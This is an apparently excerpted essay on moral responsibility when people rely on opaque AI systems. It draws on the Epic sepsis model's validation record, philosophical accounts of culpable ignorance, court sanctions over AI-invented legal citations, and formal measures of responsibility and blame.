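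The adopter still has no way to notice their own overconfidence. Clifford suggests that people who can't yet control their thoughts need "a plain rule dealing with overt acts". A shelter might set a rule that adopters can follow however sure they feel, such as requiring a vet's opinion whenever the animal is going to a home with children and nobody independent has tested the program on similar photographs.

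The rule will sometimes waste money. The vet leaves an adopter worse off by 1 on average if their 99 per cent confidence is justified, but better off by 13 if the evidence supports only 85 per cent. So the rule is worth having if more than about one in fourteen of these adopters is that overconfident.

Clifford also thinks that someone who already holds a strong belief can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. That is a reason for the vet to examine the animal before hearing the score.

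Following the evidence won't prevent every mistake, since an adopter might have no duty to pay for the vet if the sellers deceived them with faked test results.

### Acting while in doubt

There is no vet in Babushkina's thought experiment. She says that if the output isn't a good reason to believe the animal is a dog, the adopter lacks sufficient reason to decide either way. That is true of deciding whether it is a dog, but the adopter can still decide what to do. With these values, an 85 per cent chance that it is a dog is a good reason to decline.

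Declining is worth 0 only because the adopter loses nothing by going home without a pet. A doctor who declines to treat a patient may be leaving him to die. She can also rely on her own examination instead of the output, which is different from doing nothing.

If declining means giving up a lot and no check is available, the user may still be able to act in a way that can be undone. Suppose the adopter can keep the animal in a secure pen for two weeks and will know by the end what it is. If using the pen subtracts 3 from the payoff, this option is worth 5.5 if a wolf can do no damage there, and 2.5 if it would do damage of 20. Both are better than declining. But temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. The children may become attached to the animal on the first day, and a provisional diagnosis may stay in a patient's notes for years.

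The adopter can also tell the family that the animal might be a wolf. The warning doesn't make the animal any more likely to be a dog, but it lets the family take precautions or refuse. If precautions cut the harm from a wolf to 50, adopting at 85 per cent is worth 1 instead of −6.5. Disclosure takes almost no effort and can be combined with any of the other choices. If Babushkina's duty is owed to the people at risk, they can also reasonably expect to be told. But a warning doesn't help people who can't act on it, such as a toddler.

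A vet's check is usually the best choice when it is cheap and prompt, because no other choice lets the adopter take nearly all the dogs and none of the wolves.

### Checking when time is short

Babushkina holds that AI should "never be employed without additional truth-validating methods". The rule is easiest to defend when a check is quick and a mistake would be irreversible. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same system controlled a weapon that could fire without approval, there might be nobody able to stop it.

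The rule is harder to defend when people don't have time to check. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

Suppose a system flags 1,000 patients, of whom 250 have sepsis, and 10 per cent of those would die even if treated at once. If each hour of delay raises that figure by 0.4 percentage points, a laboratory check that takes three hours will cost about three lives. It will also spare 750 patients antibiotics they don't need. Waiting for the laboratory is right only if unnecessary antibiotics do each of those patients as much harm, on average, as a 1 in 250 risk of death. (The real cost of delay could be higher or lower, since an association doesn't establish how many deaths the delay causes.)

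A nurse who spends five minutes examining each patient causes much less delay. On the same assumptions, that delay would cause about one death for every 12,000 patients flagged, and she could probably rule out sepsis in many of them. Doctors can also take blood for testing, start antibiotics at once and stop them if the results are reassuring. Babushkina's wording doesn't require the check to come before the action, so her rule can still apply in most emergencies if it allows people to act first and check afterwards.

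The rule is less suited to systems that make many small decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, list the cases the system must refer to her, and inspect its work afterwards. It argues that she is still answerable for what the system does, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

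Her precautions concern the system rather than each output, and her rule about which cases to refer has to cover those where a mistake would be serious. Babushkina's rule is too strict if it requires checking every output, but it is reasonable if it requires somebody to check the system on similar cases, and to check individual outputs when the expected harm of an error outweighs the burden of checking.

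### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that hospitals use to keep patients' records. It also sells a sepsis model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that Epic developed the model using data from three health systems, collected between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before independent researchers had published a test of it.

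Epic reported an area under the curve of 76 to 83 per cent. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 63 per cent. The following results are for an alert threshold of 6.

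| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Without an alert, a doctor would have put the chance of sepsis at about 7 per cent, so an alert raised that by only about five percentage points. In 183 cases, or one in every 38 alerts, the model picked out a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

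University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it, whereas a doctor wants to know about the cases she hasn't noticed yet. Epic's figure was accurate for a different task, just as BCSE's success rate is accurate for a different kind of photograph.

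The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect what a doctor already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. A doctor who took the model's alert as a second opinion might have been getting her own opinion back, like the adopter whose two programs both rely on the snow.

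Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's claim that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but could only have increased the number of missed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply that customers could find information about the model's accuracy on its website for users. The researchers complained that such documents are confidential, have not been peer-reviewed and may not reflect how well a model works in practice.

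### What a hospital could have found out

A hospital could have discovered most of this without Epic's permission to see inside the model. It could have let the model calculate scores without showing them to staff, waited a few months and compared the scores with the patients' eventual diagnoses. It would have learned how many alerts to expect, how many of them would be correct and how many cases the model would miss. It could also have compared the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic order to learn how often the model flagged sepsis before a doctor recognized it.

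Such a test takes skilled staff. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) calls on health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate these models. But using an untested model takes staff time too. If each of Michigan's 6,971 alerts had taken ten minutes to investigate, staff would have spent about 1,160 hours on them in under a year, mostly on patients without sepsis. A few hundred hours of testing would have been worthwhile, provided the hospital was prepared to change the threshold or switch the model off.

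A hospital couldn't have assumed that Michigan's results applied to it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that independent tests of the original model produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the best of Epic's own figures. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Some hospitals may therefore have had a fairly good model, but they would have needed to run their own test to know.

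Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. This time the results were at least roughly as good as Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86). The new model also still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

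Its alerts are still mostly wrong. When the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The researchers also had to leave out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients had become septic within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

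The study didn't examine whether the model improved patients' outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have overstated the model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the antibiotics and cultures that later count as evidence of sepsis. They recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's prediction models usually did worse in independent tests than in Epic's own, and it makes the same recommendation for those models in general.

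According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original. By then, four years of published results had given any organisation that had never tested the original a reason to test it.

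## Judging afterwards whether ignorance excuses

Skipping a check often has no bad consequences, and people tend to ask what the person who skipped it knew only after someone has been harmed. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an opaque classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. When Ruth, one of the doctors, first logs in, she closes a window offering the user guide. The guide warns that the classifier often misses pneumonia on X-rays from portable bedside machines, because its developers trained it on X-rays of patients who could stand. Three weeks later, the classifier outputs "no pneumonia" for an elderly patient's bedside X-ray. Ruth stops his antibiotics, and he dies of pneumonia.

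Anyone judging Ruth has to ask, in order, whether it was wrong to stop the antibiotics, whether she was ignorant of what made it wrong, and whether her ignorance was her own fault. If the decision wasn't wrong, she usually needs no excuse. If it was wrong and she knew why, she can't plead ignorance. The third question matters only if she did something wrong without knowing what made it wrong.

Even whether the act was wrong depends on the standard. On the objective view, stopping the antibiotics was wrong because the man had pneumonia. On the prospective view, it was also wrong if Ruth's evidence includes the warning that a reasonable doctor would have read, but perhaps not if it includes only what she actually used. Discussions of excuses usually start from an objectively wrong act and bring in the person's knowledge only at the question of blame.

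### What a person may need to be aware of

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy: the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it.

A benefits officer clicks "confirm", thinking that she is saving a file, and the system stops a family's payments. She knows that she is clicking a button but doesn't know that she is stopping anyone's payments, which is the description of her act that matters.

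Suppose a recruiter ranks applicants with a program that he knows marks down women who have taken maternity leave, and he thinks this is ordinary business. Some philosophers hold that he knows enough to be blamed, because he knows about the feature that makes his conduct wrong. Others think he must also believe that he is doing wrong.

A police officer who passes on a face match may foresee that an innocent person will have to answer questions, but not that this person will spend months in jail. Zimmerman thinks people are to blame for a consequence only if they believed that something of exactly that kind could happen. Other philosophers require only that they believed somebody might come to harm, as the officer did.

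Finally, a nurse may follow an output, wrongly believing that the software won't let her override it. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks we can blame people only if they believed they had an alternative, but Carolina Sartorio disagrees. The nurse's belief seems a poor excuse if it played no part in her decision and she would have followed the output anyway.

Ruth knew that she was stopping a patient's antibiotics, that this could kill someone with pneumonia, and that she could have asked a radiologist instead. She didn't know that the AI output she relied on was close to worthless for this kind of X-ray.

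### Different ways of being ignorant

The philosopher Rik Peels distinguishes four ways of being ignorant of a fact. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025) set these out in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* and build a system of logic around the two that Peels thinks can fully excuse a person. Here the fact is that the classifier often misses pneumonia on bedside X-rays.

| Peels's term | Ruth's state of mind | Can it excuse her fully? |
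|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving ignorance | She believes the classifier works just as well on bedside X-rays | Yes |
| Deep ignorance | It has never crossed her mind that the type of X-ray might matter | Yes |
| Suspending ignorance | She has wondered about it and hasn't made up her mind | No, only partly |
| Warrantless ignorance | She believes the classifier misses these cases, but only because of a baseless rumour | No |

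In the last row, Ruth's belief is true, but she doesn't know it is, because she lacks good grounds for it. It would still be absurd for her to say, "I only suspected it because of a rumour, so you can't blame me." In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is famous for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman doesn't know that it is arsenic, but he is as much to blame as if he did.

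Peels illustrates the other rows with a father who gives his daughter poisoned chocolate. In one version, he had no reason to suspect the poison, and he isn't to blame. In another, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He remembers that his family often leaves bars open, and gives it to her anyway. He is less to blame than if he had known it was poisoned, but he has been reckless.

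Kubyshkina and her co-authors represent what a person considers possible as a set of "worlds". In each world, a statement can be true, false or neither, and "neither" means the person isn't considering it. They write Iφ for "the person is excusably ignorant that φ". It holds in the actual world if φ is true there but isn't true in any other world the person considers. If Ruth is sure the classifier can handle bedside X-rays, the statement that it can't is false in every other world she considers. If the question has never occurred to her, the statement is neither true nor false in them. She is excusably ignorant in both cases. Once she takes the possibility seriously, the statement is true in at least one of those worlds, and she no longer has a full excuse. An announcement can have this effect, as with the news about the chocolate.

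The formula depends only on what a person considers possible at the time. It gives the same result for Ruth as for a doctor at another hospital who never received a guide, if neither has thought of the danger. To tell them apart, a judge has to know why each was ignorant.

### The earlier failure

In 1983, Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that what they later do is wrong. Ruth's benighting act was closing the guide. If she was to blame for that, she may also be to blame for the death, even though she didn't know the danger when she stopped the antibiotics. Most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance, which is ignorance the person is to blame for, is not a full excuse.

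An earlier failure undermines the excuse of ignorance only if it caused the ignorance. Suppose the guide had said nothing about bedside X-rays. Ruth would have been just as careless to close it, but reading it wouldn't have saved the patient. Or suppose the guide was sixty pages long, the warning was on page 47, and only one in ten doctors who opened it got that far. Then Ruth would probably have missed the warning even if she had opened the guide, and much of the fault would lie with whoever put the warning there.

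She must also have been able to foresee the result, at least roughly. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, gives the easy case of a student who considers studying for a test, goes to a party instead and then can't answer the questions. He also discusses a harder case from the philosopher Manuel Vargas. At 15, Jeff decides to become a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. It works, and he stays one. As a middle-aged manager, he cruelly dismisses long-serving employees without realising how he comes across. He seems blameworthy, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen this.

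Ruth would be more like Jeff if she had closed the guide out of a habit she picked up as a teenager from closing advertisements. Timpe thinks cases like Jeff's are less of a problem than Vargas supposes. Either way, a judge doesn't need to go back to Ruth's teens, because she closed the guide as an adult, in a hospital, and anyone who closes a guide to medical software can foresee missing a warning.

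### The regress argument

Was Ruth to blame for closing the guide? Zimmerman and Rosen argue that this question leads back to earlier and earlier acts. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. People can't simply choose what to believe. They are therefore to blame for being ignorant only if they are to blame for some earlier act or omission that caused it.
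3. The same rule applies to that earlier act. They are to blame for it only if they knew it was wrong, or if they were to blame for not knowing.
4. If they didn't know it was wrong, a still earlier act must explain why they are to blame for not knowing, and so on.
5. The chain can end only with something they did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.
6. So a person is to blame for a wrong act only if they knew it was wrong in this way, or if it resulted from an earlier act that they knew was wrong.

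Suppose Ruth closed the guide because nobody on her ward reads such things, and it didn't occur to her that she was doing anything wrong. Perhaps a lecturer had told her class always to read safety information, and she missed it because she was texting a friend. If she thought at the time that texting in the lecture was wrong, she may be to blame for the death years later. If she didn't, we have to look for another earlier act that she thought was wrong, and we probably won't find one.

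Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame for ignorant wrongdoing much less often than we suppose. Rosen is more sceptical and concludes that we can hardly ever tell whether they are to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that he thinks a conscious wrong is hard to distinguish from ordinary weakness. Ruth may have thought "I ought to read this", then "it's probably the same as the last one", and closed the guide only after talking herself out of her first opinion. If so, she no longer believed she was doing wrong. Rosen attributes this difficulty to "the opacity of the mind", and a judge trying to work out what Ruth was thinking does seem as badly placed as Ruth was with the classifier.

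The argument also applies to ignorance of morality. The recruiter who sees nothing wrong in marking down mothers would be blameless unless he had once knowingly refused to question his views. Most philosophers think an argument with this result must contain a mistake, but they disagree about where.

### Four replies

The mildest reply is that a person can be aware of something without thinking about it. If a colleague had asked Ruth whether doctors should read the safety information for new equipment, she would have said "of course". She had this belief when she closed the guide, though she wasn't thinking about it. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional. Levy objects that we can expect people to do only what they could arrive at by conscious reasoning, and that nobody reasons consciously from a belief they aren't thinking about. But beliefs often influence us without coming to mind.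 Someone who needs a break may decide to go to the park partly because they believe it is a nice place, without thinking so in words.

Other philosophers say that Ruth can be to blame without having been aware of anything, as long as she should have known and could have known. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long dispute with the staff distracts her, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She loves the dog and had no reason to expect the dispute, yet she seems to be to blame. On this view, Ruth is to blame if she had the time and ability to find the warning, but not if she was in the fourteenth hour of a shift with thirty patients waiting.

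It is hard to say what "could have known" means here. It is natural to say that Ruth could have opened a safety guide that night if she does so on nine out of ten similar nights, but not if she does so on one in fifty. But someone may rarely do a thing because they don't care about it, and that shouldn't excuse them.

A third group holds that blame depends on the quality of a person's will, meaning how much they care about other people's interests. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for the slave even if he has never wondered whether slavery is wrong. On this view, the recruiter is likely to be blameworthy. Ruth has a stronger excuse, because most defenders of the view blame a person only if they knew the relevant facts, and she didn't know about the bedside X-rays. They would ask instead whether closing the guide showed indifference to her patients. Critics object that it is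 unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to do better.

William FitzPatrick traces culpable ignorance to intellectual vices such as arrogance, laziness and lack of curiosity. He imagines a ruthless businessman, Mr Potter, who thinks his methods are acceptable because he has always dismissed anyone who questioned them. FitzPatrick holds that Potter is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to overcome it and his vices explain why he didn't. Levy replies that Potter doesn't see his vices as vices, so from his own point of view he has no reason to change.

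The table applies these views to four versions of Ruth, assuming that she had not knowingly done wrong at some earlier time.

| Why Ruth didn't read the guide | Regress argument | Dispositional awareness | Capacity to know | Quality of will | Intellectual vice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thought "I really shouldn't skip this", but wanted her break | To blame | To blame | To blame | To blame | To blame |
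| She closed it out of habit, though she believed doctors should read such guides | Excused | To blame | To blame | Excused | To blame if the habit is laziness |
| She was certain that a doctor with her experience didn't need it | Excused | Excused | To blame | Excused, unless she was indifferent to the risk | To blame |
| An emergency called her away, and she forgot to go back to it | Excused | To blame | To blame | Excused | Excused |

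The overconfident Ruth in the third row is the most worrying, because she is the user most likely to cause harm again and three of the five views would probably excuse her.

The capacity view is the most practical for judging someone else's decision. Hospital records can show how busy the shift was, how long the guide was and how many of Ruth's colleagues read it, but no record shows what she was thinking when she closed the guide. The view's weakness is that a judge who applies it treats an honest lapse of memory like arrogance. This matters less if the judge uses the view to decide whether Ruth was at fault, and then considers her reasons when deciding how severely to blame her.

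### When nobody could have known

Müller states the case for excusing users of opaque systems as "I cannot be responsible for what I cannot know". This is false as a general claim, though it is true of the father in Peels's first version of the poisoned chocolate case, who could not have known that there was any danger.

The doctor with two classifiers, one accurate and one that will pick a lethal drug, can't know which is which. If she follows one of them anyway and the patient dies, she can't defend herself by saying that she couldn't have known it was the faulty one. She knew that it might be, and she could have sent a sample to the laboratory.

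Müller's own example is also a case in which ignorance didn't excuse. The runner Oscar Pistorius shot his girlfriend through a closed toilet door and said he had believed there was a burglar behind it. A court nonetheless convicted him of murder, because he had meant to kill whoever was there. Müller also says that guilt depends partly on what a person should have known, so he presumably doesn't think that ignorance is always an excuse.

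A better version of his claim is that people aren't responsible for harm if they couldn't have known there was a serious risk of it. Does a user who knows that a system is opaque already know there is such a risk?

Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who knows that they don't know whether an animal has significant moral status is to blame if they eat it, even if their uncertainty is nobody's fault. They knew they were ignorant, and that should have stopped them. By the same reasoning, a doctor who knows that she has no idea how a classifier works shouldn't stake a patient's life on it, and she might be to blame if she does.

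But a doctor can know how often a system is wrong without knowing how it works, just as she can know paracetamol's record. If she has good evidence that a classifier is right 995 times in 1,000 on X-rays like this one, she learns nothing more about the size of the risk from knowing that it is opaque. If she realises she has no such evidence, she is like the father who has heard the news about the chocolate. So a user who knows a system is opaque knows she is taking an unmeasured risk only if she also knows she has no good evidence of its reliability.

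Ruth might reply that she knew classifiers make mistakes, but not that this one had a problem with bedside X-rays. A lawyer in Illinois said something similar to a court after citing a case that ChatGPT had invented. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, she said she knew that AI systems "hallucinate", or make things up, but not that they could make up case law. She had published an article about the dangers of using AI without checking it, and another court had already penalised her for invalid citations from ChatGPT. In December 2025, the Illinois court fined her $10,000 and her firm $50,000. Even without that history, she should have looked up the case, because she knew that AI systems make things up.

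### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have now dealt with so many invented citations that we can see how an excuse of ignorance stops being accepted over time. The lawyer may be ignorant about the particular citation, which they think is real, or about the general risk that chatbots invent cases.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers in New York filed a brief with citations from ChatGPT. Seven of the cases didn't exist, according to a later appeal court ruling, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). One of them named a real judge as a member of the panel. The lawyer who had done the research testified that he hadn't thought ChatGPT could make up cases, which was just about believable in early 2023. But he and his colleague went on defending the cases after the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of them. The judge found that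 the lawyer who had done the research had known the cases very probably didn't exist and had consciously avoided confirming it. The judge added that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after the airline's objection, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

Until the airline objected, the lawyer could say that the possibility had never occurred to him. The objection, like the news about the poisoned chocolate, meant that he had to take the possibility seriously.

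In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist and denied using AI to prepare her argument. The court thought that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either could amount to contempt of court, though the judges decided not to start proceedings. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of his 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist. The court didn't treat this as contempt, because he hadn't known that they were false, but it still reported him to his regulator for failing to check. It also noted that lawyers already had plenty of official guidance about the risks of AI.

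In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Fletcher* on a lawyer who had filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer said she had learned of the errors only when the court pointed them out. The judges had no reason to doubt this, but they still fined her $2,500. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks of AI had ever been an excuse for not checking its output, "it is certainly no longer so". Elrod cited years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges, along with a database that by then listed 239 cases of American lawyers filing invented material.

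In all three rulings, lawyers had a duty to check, but the courts treated ignorance differently. In *Mata*, the judge inferred bad faith from what the lawyer did after a specific warning. In *Ayinde*, the solicitor didn't know the cases were false, which protected him from a finding of contempt but not from a complaint to his regulator. In *Fletcher*, the court accepted that the lawyer didn't know about the errors but still held her at fault, because by 2026 any lawyer should have known the risk. This is close to the capacity view, because it didn't matter whether she had thought about the risk when she filed the brief.

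This seems reasonable for lawyers, who have professional guidance and can look up a case in minutes. It would be harsher on someone who had never used a chatbot and had no lawyer. The errors are also becoming harder to notice. Elrod observes that chatbots now often attach false quotations to real cases, so a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists may miss the false quotation.

Once a lawyer has had a specific warning, the date by which lawyers in general should have known of the risk no longer matters. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. He believed it was accurate, although the clerk's discovery had given him reason to doubt it. Law360's *4 Attys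 Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a Kansas lawyer who read a filing without checking its citations, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

Some lawyers do check, but poorly. In a New York case, the defendants' lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge found bad faith because the lawyer either knew that the cases didn't support his arguments or consciously avoided finding out. He had filed false citations three times, twice after the court had questioned him about them. His client lost the case by default.

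These rulings support Zimmerman and Rosen more than one might expect. In *Fletcher*, the court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been honest. Instead, she first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. She may have done wrong in ignorance when she filed the brief, but she seems to have misled the judges about it knowingly. The heaviest criticism in *Mata* and *Ayinde* also concerned what the lawyers told the court afterwards. Under the regress argument, though, the *Fletcher* lawyer might have been blameless for the brief itself, and the court plainly thought she was to blame for it.

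Being at fault doesn't always lead to a penalty. In October 2026, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case, but imposed no sanction. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), the rules limit sanctions to what is enough to deter a repeat, and a magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer.

### Judging as if the outcome were unknown

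Anyone judging Ruth knows that her patient died and that the guide contained the one sentence that would have saved him. Knowing this makes the danger look more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group thought the city had been negligent. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. Trying to correct the bias in a further group made no significant difference.

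So reminding Ruth's judges to be fair probably isn't enough. A hospital could give reviewers her file as it stood on the day she closed the guide, mixed with similar files in which nothing went wrong, without telling them which patients died. If they think a reasonable doctor would have read the guide, their opinion is worth much more than one formed after reading the post-mortem report.

The outcome can still be evidence of what a person did. Suppose one doctor in five skips the guide, and the classifier's errors kill 4 in 1,000 of those doctors' patients and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else's. If all a judge knows is that such an error killed a patient, the chance that the doctor skipped the guide rises from 20 to 50 per cent. But the login records show that Ruth skipped it, and once the judge knows that, the death is no further evidence that she was careless. The other doctors who skipped the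 guide were just as careless, though nearly all of them harmed nobody.

Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that outcomes also explain our reaction to people like Alessandra. They think we see the suffering dog, assume she can't have cared enough, and blame her for that. The evidence for this is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments from 2019 in which people's judgments about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had a fair chance to remember.

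Luck affects how courts treat lawyers too. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), a lawyer had copied two non-existent cases from someone else's brief without checking them. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the court only admonished him, partly because he hadn't meant to mislead anyone, was sorry, and had cited the cases for a legal standard that nobody disputed. That last reason was a matter of luck, since he would have been just as careless if the whole appeal had depended on the citations.

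## Dividing responsibility among developer, organisation and user

The developers and the hospital could also have prevented the death of Ruth's patient. The developers had chosen to train the classifier on X-rays of patients who could stand, and the hospital could have told its doctors not to use it on bedside X-rays. A decision that rests on an opaque system usually involves at least three parties who know different things about the system: the developer that built it, the organisation that put it to use, and the user who based the decision on its output.

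Suppose a council uses an opaque classifier to look for fraud in applications for emergency housing grants. The developer reports in a validation study that one in five "high risk" scores is wrong when the applicant earns cash wages. The council's purchasing manager forwards the report unread to the three members of the grants panel, who do not read it either. They all rely on the brochure, which gives an error rate of 2 per cent. The classifier then scores an honest cleaner who earns cash wages "high risk", and the panel refuses her the grant.

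### Putting numbers on responsibility and blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern offer one measure that depends on the facts and another that depends on what the person knew.

A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's act. If the outcome already depended on the act, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the act wasn't a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

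Suppose the panel refused the cleaner 3–0. If one member had voted for her, she would still have lost 2–1. One colleague would have had to switch first, so k is 1 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the panel refused her 2–1, either member who voted against her could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1. The member who voted for her has a degree of 0.

If the panel always follows the score, the developer's degree of responsibility is 1 however the members voted, because fixing the fault would have got the cleaner her grant. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, and after a 3–0 vote those of the developer and the three members add up to 2.5.

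A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same would be true of ten officials who each refused one applicant, knowing that exactly one of the ten scores was wrong but not which one.

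A panel member who knows that the vote will be 3–0 has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the score is wrong, and none if it is right, because then there is no wrongful refusal. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the score is wrong, so her degree of blame is 0.02 × 1/2, or 0.01. If she had used the validation report's figure of 20 per cent, her degree of blame would have been 0.20 × 1/2, or 0.10.

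### Whose knowledge should count

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure. The drug is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies. The doctor had no idea of the danger, so the degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the side effect is well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree of blame is high.

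They also consider what a person believes after the event. Once the panel members learn that the cleaner was honest, they know the score was wrong, and the calculation gives 0.50. So a member's blame for the same vote could be 0.01, 0.10 or 0.50.

A person's actual beliefs matter for judging their intentions. A member who knew that the score was wrong and refused the cleaner anyway would have done something much worse than not reading a report. It makes more sense to judge carelessness by the beliefs a person should have had, for the same reason that culpable ignorance isn't a full excuse. Otherwise a member could cut her blame from 0.10 to 0.01 by not opening the report.

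The figure of 0.50 could be fair, even though it looks like pure hindsight. Perhaps anyone who read the report would have realised that the panel should ask applicants like the cleaner for an employer's letter, which would have cleared her. The lawyer in the drug example argues the same way, from what the doctor should have read to what a simple test would have revealed. The result therefore depends on how much checking the members owed the cleaner, which the measure can't determine.

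What people ought to have known also depends on their position. The table compares the parties' blame when an honest cleaner who is paid in cash and scored "high risk" is refused a grant. It assumes that the developer and the manager expected the panel to follow the score, and that without the classifier the panel would have given her the grant.

| | Degree of responsibility after a 3–0 vote | Blame, given what they believed | Blame, given what they ought to have believed |
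|---|---|---|---|
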